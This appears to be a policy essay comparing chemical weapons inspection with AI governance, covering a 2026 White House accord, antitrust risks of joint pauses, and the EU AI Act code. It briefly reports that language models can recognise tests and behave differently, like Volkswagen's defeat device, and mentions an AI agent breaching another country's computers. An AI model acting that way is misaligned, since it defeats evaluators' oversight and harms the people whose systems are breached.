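Measurement is the biggest difference between chemical weapons control and AI. The OPCW has approved 30 laboratories in 25 countries to analyse environmental samples, and they have to keep passing its tests. In 2024 Ukraine gave the OPCW a grenade and soil from a trench, and two of the laboratories, working separately, found the same tear gas. A government that distrusts one laboratory can check the result from another. AI institutes can't yet offer that assurance, because small differences in method changed the results of their joint exercises.

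AI also has no equivalent of 140 grams per kilometre. A government could ask for a model to refuse 99.9% of dangerous requests, but the result would depend on which requests the testers chose and how hard they tried to trick the model. Even a good test can lose its value once companies design for it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of diesel cars recognised the official test and reduced some emissions only during the test. Language models can sometimes recognise a test too, and they may behave differently even if nobody programmed them to.

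The treaty's procedures would be easier to copy. American officials could escort foreign testers into an AI company, as they do at the Ohio plant. The testers would run an agreed set of tests on the company's own computers and leave with the results but not the model. This would partly answer the White House's objection to giving British testers early access. The company would also know in advance how long the visit could last and who would decide what the testers could see. Bailey's warning would still apply, because a skilled visitor might learn something from the model's answers about how it works.

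AI inspectors would have to visit more often, since a developer can release several models in the five or six years between inspections of a chemical plant. But the OPCW covers more than 5,000 inspectable sites, while only a few companies build frontier models. With 200 inspections a year, an AI body could visit ten developers 20 times each.

The treaty's pressure on outsiders would be harder to reproduce for AI. American chemical companies wanted the United States to join partly because they would have lost trade if it stayed out. Countries that agreed to inspect AI models could refuse to buy from developers that had not admitted inspectors, but if the United States stayed out, they would give up most of the leading models. The European Union might have a large enough market to try this, but New Zealand would not.

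The AI companies' Frontier Model Forum could copy the reform that followed the Christchurch Call without a treaty or an agreed measure of danger. It could appoint government and civil society advisers and adopt an emergency procedure that specifies whom to tell, and how soon, when a company's agent breaks into another country's computers. With such a procedure in place, Australia could have checked whether OpenAI followed it after the Medicare breach by comparing the date OpenAI learned of the breach with the date of its warning.

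## The case for and against government brokering

The White House accord of September 2026 prompted most of the arguments about whether governments should broker companies' promises. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

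The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually distrusts regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called the accord (also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities) "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued that the accord would work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

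Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, wanted law from the start. He told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the laboratories' intentions matched the public interest, but Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation.

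### Speed

A government can obtain a promise from AI companies in weeks, while a law can take years to come into force. The first White House commitments were announced 11 weeks after the opening meeting. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until August 2026. In June, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, but he was arguing for a faster law rather than for doing without one.

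A promise that companies make quickly may still take a long time to have any effect. The first deadline under the September accord is at the end of December, and two years after the Seoul summit some signatories had not published a safety framework. Legislatures can also act faster than people expect. California passed its frontier AI law within a year of the bill's introduction, although the governor had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024.

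Speed is therefore a good reason for governments to ask companies for promises while a legislature works on a law. That reason was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because Congress has since had more than three years to write one.

### What only a government knows

Governments have information about threats that companies and international bodies lack, such as the classified nuclear knowledge that informed Anthropic's filter. They can also talk to rival states in ways that companies can't. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents during President Xi's visit in September.

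Officials could also do all of this under a statute. A bank regulator, for example, shares fraud warnings with banks it can also fine. The argument therefore supports involving governments, but not necessarily through promises.

### Antitrust

AI companies can break antitrust law by agreeing with each other to take safety precautions. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the motive, such as agreements to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

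#### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Musk's xAI, in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made a deal to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The four want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

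Plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was a deal. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, they have had to offer facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Four executives endorsed an idea in public, but their reported statements contain no terms, dates or penalties.

The companies still have reason to worry, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times its losses. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year, and the companies would owe them $360 million.

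Amodei had foreseen the problem and used his essay to ask the government to mediate between the laboratories, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law, which is true of anything a company does alone. Rugaber and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model the day before the accord, and such a decision involves no agreement with a competitor.

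#### Why a credible pause is the riskiest

Felstead describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a danger test pauses work on it and notifies its rivals, who then pause work on similar models. A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so each would want to know that the others had stopped too. To trust one another, they would need written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but the same documents would prove in court that an agreement existed.

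The companies could not count on safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against professional engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to want to spend years litigating the question.

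#### What cover a government can give

A White House invitation does not by itself protect the companies from antitrust law. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave oil companies no immunity. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards. These meetings are probably lawful, since competitors often write standards together, but an agreement there on when to release models would be as legally risky as one made in private.

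Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow one earlier in the year while working on the annual defence bill. By autumn the idea had powerful opponents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse".

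In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most of the answers, published in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competitors. Another thought the 1978 decision might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition. This expert still preferred guidance, because an agency can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law. A third wanted to regulate AI in advance instead. The Chamber gave no names or count, so the answers are better evidence of the arguments than of how many experts hold each view.

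Companies currently have little guidance on cooperating with competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines from 2000 at the end of its term. The two agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026. A company can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Neither guidelines nor letters bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers.

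The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and companies that follow such an agreement have a legal defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers of masks and other medical goods coordinate. The attorney general would first have to find that no less anticompetitive method would work, and it is uncertain whether a slowdown in AI would qualify.

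Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing test methods or warnings, but much less likely to be true of a pause. A government can offer legal protection that the OECD or the UN cannot, but the American government has not yet offered much. It could remove most of the difficulty by passing a law because, as Felstead points out, companies that stop because a statute requires it are not conspiring.

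### One set of promises

A company that sells in dozens of countries would rather satisfy one set of requirements than dozens. Londoño makes a domestic version of this argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI. Londoño accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it overrides state laws, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

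Only a statute allows governments to penalise developers. California and the European Union can both fine a developer regardless of what it has promised the White House. Brokering has also produced its own patchwork of commitments. Between July 2023 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made joint promises at the White House (twice), in Seoul, in New Delhi, in Paris and through Dumfries House. The six texts overlap, but compliance officers still have to read them all.

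This is the weakest argument in favour. It would be stronger if each new host reused the previous text and changed only what was necessary, as the British and South Koreans did with much of the 2023 list.

### Promises that a court can use

A public promise can have legal force even if nobody intended it to. American privacy policy is an example. European law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection, so in 2000 the US government and the European Commission agreed on a set of privacy principles. American companies could certify to the Commerce Department that they followed the principles. Joining was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false certification as deception, and it has brought dozens of cases under this arrangement and its successors.

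Most of the FTC's cases were against companies that still advertised a certification they had let lapse, which is easy to prove. The FTC rarely had to show that a company had mishandled anyone's data. Similarly, it would be far easier to prove that an AI company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than that it had given too little "priority" to research on social risks.

A company that sells shares to the public is also liable to investors for false statements in its prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers have to be careful about how they describe its safety commitments there. Legislators can also base laws on what companies have already promised, as California did with safety frameworks. This makes precise promises more valuable and gives brokers a reason to insist on dates and documents, even if companies then agree to fewer commitments.

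### Whether promises displace law

The most common objection is that promises from companies make a law less likely. On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and rejected calls for guardrails. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously committed to them. If legislators conclude that the problem is being handled, the companies will have avoided a law while giving up almost nothing.

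In earlier cases, binding law followed industry self-regulation slowly or not at all. In 2000 the US Federal Trade Commission decided that internet companies' self-regulation was not protecting people's privacy and asked Congress for a law. A new chairman dropped the request the following year, and by 2025 Congress still had not passed a general privacy law. In Europe, a binding limit on car emissions came only a decade after carmakers made a promise on them.

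But a promise can displace a law only if the law would otherwise have passed, and in September 2026 no federal bill was close to passing. Trump opposed legislation both before and after the accord. The accord leaves room for later laws, and Londoño, who praised it, still wants a federal statute. The objection therefore has limited force against the September signing. It will have more in 2027, when a company asked to support a bill can reply that it has already hired an auditor.

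### Companies as authors

For critics, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta having drafted the accord is reason enough to distrust it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei is worried about the race, but not enough to delay selling shares. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* goes further and argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently crush his competitors.

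A rule that a company supports for selfish reasons might still prevent a disaster, but the company's interests affect the details it chooses. Suppose a rule requires an audit that costs $20 million. Google could easily afford this, but a start-up with $30 million in revenue would have to close or sell itself, so it would have drafted the rule differently.

Amodei compared METR's outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf's best point is his reply that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot fine Anthropic or shut it down.

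Officials need help from the companies' engineers, but they can take comments from companies and still write the final text themselves, as the White House largely did in 2023. The objection therefore counts heavily against the 2026 accord but less against brokering in general.

### Requests without legal authority

A government that brokers promises gets used to making informal requests. The government's messages to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 in June, and to OpenAI and Anthropic about Britain's institute in September, were requests rather than orders.

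A government order must rest on a legal power, and the company can ask a judge whether that power exists. But a government can make a request by telephone, and if the company agrees, there may be no decision to appeal and nothing for the public to read. Companies have had good reason not to refuse such requests since the export controls on Anthropic.

American courts set some limits on how officials can pressure companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. The case involved a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. Officials may still try to persuade companies, and judges decide from the circumstances whether a company would have taken their words as a threat. Whether releasing an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. To enforce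 these limits, a company would have to sue a government that regulates it, buys from it and decides what it may export.

Informality is mainly useful in an emergency. Anthropic and OpenAI could settle with the government what to publish about the weaknesses in cryptography without a formal procedure, which might have been slower or revealed too much. This argument is weaker for the request about Britain, which would have applied to every new model and so lasted longer than the days or weeks of an emergency.

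This is the most serious objection to brokering by a company's home government, because better-written promises would not fix it, although published procedures would help. Both Cato and the left-leaning Center for American Progress have criticised the government's secret testing framework, though they agree on little else. In August, Londoño concluded that a voluntary, unpublished framework would not reassure anyone (Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*).

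### National advantage and people outside the room

A government that brokers while having its own AI industry has a stake in the result. After the signing, Trump described AI as a race with China in which there would be no "second place". He had agreed to the incident channel with Xi only the week before, but asked, "Why would I want to do anything?" A president who thinks safety cooperation benefits a rival is unlikely to pass on test results that might help it catch up.

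All governments have national interests in AI. France promotes Mistral, and Britain wants AI companies to invest there. National interest sometimes favours openness, as it did in December when American agencies warned the whole world to replace old cryptography. It conflicts with openness when sharing information would reduce the country's lead. Having several governments act as brokers reduces the problem, because when a company has made a promise to France and Canada as well as to the United States, France and Canada also ask about it.

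Most countries and nearly all campaign groups had no part in the accord. The people most exposed to a dangerous model may live in a country that has no AI company and was not invited to the talks. Defenders of small meetings usually argue that they get results, and the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to nearly everyone, has obtained no promises from companies. Yet officials could consult widely and still keep the final negotiation small. The White House consulted 20 governments in 2023, and in 2026 it could have published Zuckerberg's draft for a month of comments. The delay would hardly have mattered, since the text's first deadline was three months away.

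A new policy can undo the arrangement, whoever takes part. Britain lost its early access to American models in September and got it back in October. Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day in office. Europe's highest court struck down the US-EU privacy arrangement in 2015 and again in 2020, and each time the two sides had to negotiate a replacement. The 2023 commitments survived the change of president, so the government's own work, such as testing, passing on results and asking awkward questions, is the easiest part to lose. A statute would protect that work better, since repealing it takes a vote of both houses of Congress.

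### The European alternative

American companies also deal directly with a foreign regulator that has power over them. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how to comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models.

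Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from about 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it obeys the act, while a company that refuses must show this another way and can expect more questions.

More than two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI accepted only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright chapter.

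| Company | White House accord, 2026 | EU code, first list of signatories, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Signed | Refused |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not on the list |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed in full |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | Signed in full |

Meta declined a voluntary code tied to a law, but a year later its chief executive drafted an accord with no legal backing.

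Meta still has to obey the act. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, among other duties. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect those models from theft and report serious incidents. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine companies for breaking the act, but not for breaking the code alone.

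The code is also more specific than anything a government has brokered. A company that follows it must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. But these reports go to the Commission's AI Office, so Australia would still have depended on European officials or the company for a warning.

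Direct regulation has other limits. Countries with smaller markets, such as Australia or Kenya, could not do the same alone, and the act does not cover models that developers keep off the European market, such as Mythos 5.1. The developer's home government can also still intervene. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies, and export controls could keep a model away from European testers.

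The European method is clearly better than relying on promises made to someone else if a country can pass and enforce such a law. Brokering is one of the few options for countries that can't, and it works better when a law elsewhere already requires companies to produce documentation.

### Where the two sides part

Supporters and critics of brokering agree on more than the reactions to the accord suggest. Amodei, Londoño and the Atlantic Council all see some value in the accord and want the federal government to do more. Hardly anyone thinks officials could write good tests without the companies' help.

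Sacks and Karpf disagree about what a company will do when keeping a promise would hurt its business. Sacks's praise makes sense if the companies have accepted responsibility and will act on it. Karpf believes that a company's moral concerns and commercial interests cannot stay aligned, so it needs to fear a penalty. The record so far supports Karpf on promises that are harder to keep, since several companies have weakened their pledges to pause. It gives optimists like Sacks some support on easier promises, such as publishing a document by a deadline.

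People who see the accord as a first step toward legislation expect it to show legislators what works, while those who see it as a substitute expect the companies to use it to oppose the first serious bill. The new Congress will soon test both predictions.

A third disagreement, over who should benefit, gets less attention in Washington. For Sacks and Trump, an accord succeeds if it keeps American companies ahead and avoids a disaster at home. A British or Kenyan official would also want to know what the tests found. Someone could accept every argument for brokering and still think the United States is the wrong broker for getting those findings to other countries.

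### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats will control both houses, and Huamani reports that several of their leaders and candidates have called for sweeping action on AI. They will be able to hold hearings and summon executives without anyone's permission. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 of 100 votes under the Senate's usual rules, and overriding a veto from Trump takes two-thirds of both houses. Republicans have largely shared his position, though Hawley's hostility to the companies suggests that some may vote for a bill.

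Amodei has already published a list of what a law should contain. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation alongside steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five of them:

- requirements to assess risks;
- testing and auditing;
- outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's;
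- a speed limit to stop AI from taking over the design of its own successors entirely;
- measures to pace frontier development more generally.

The requirements on risk and auditing are the most likely to become law, because they resemble what six companies have already promised. Trump signed a text that allowed for those steps to be made law, so a veto would be awkward, though not impossible. A speed limit would directly contradict his promise never to stifle the technology. But it would do the most to solve the antitrust problem, because the companies would be slowing down under a legal duty rather than by agreement.

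The hardest bargaining may be over state laws. Londoño and others who want a single national rule would have Congress override California's rules, which Democrats are unlikely to give up for a weaker federal law. A compromise could set strong federal duties and let states regulate what Congress does not cover. If the talks fail, the accord and the state laws will both continue.

A federal law would not automatically help other countries. Congress could require every frontier developer to submit to testing and still let officials keep the results from allies. It could instead direct CAISI to share its main findings with partner institutes unless there was a specific security reason not to. Britain and Canada would then no longer depend on whether the White House allowed a company to talk to them at any given time.
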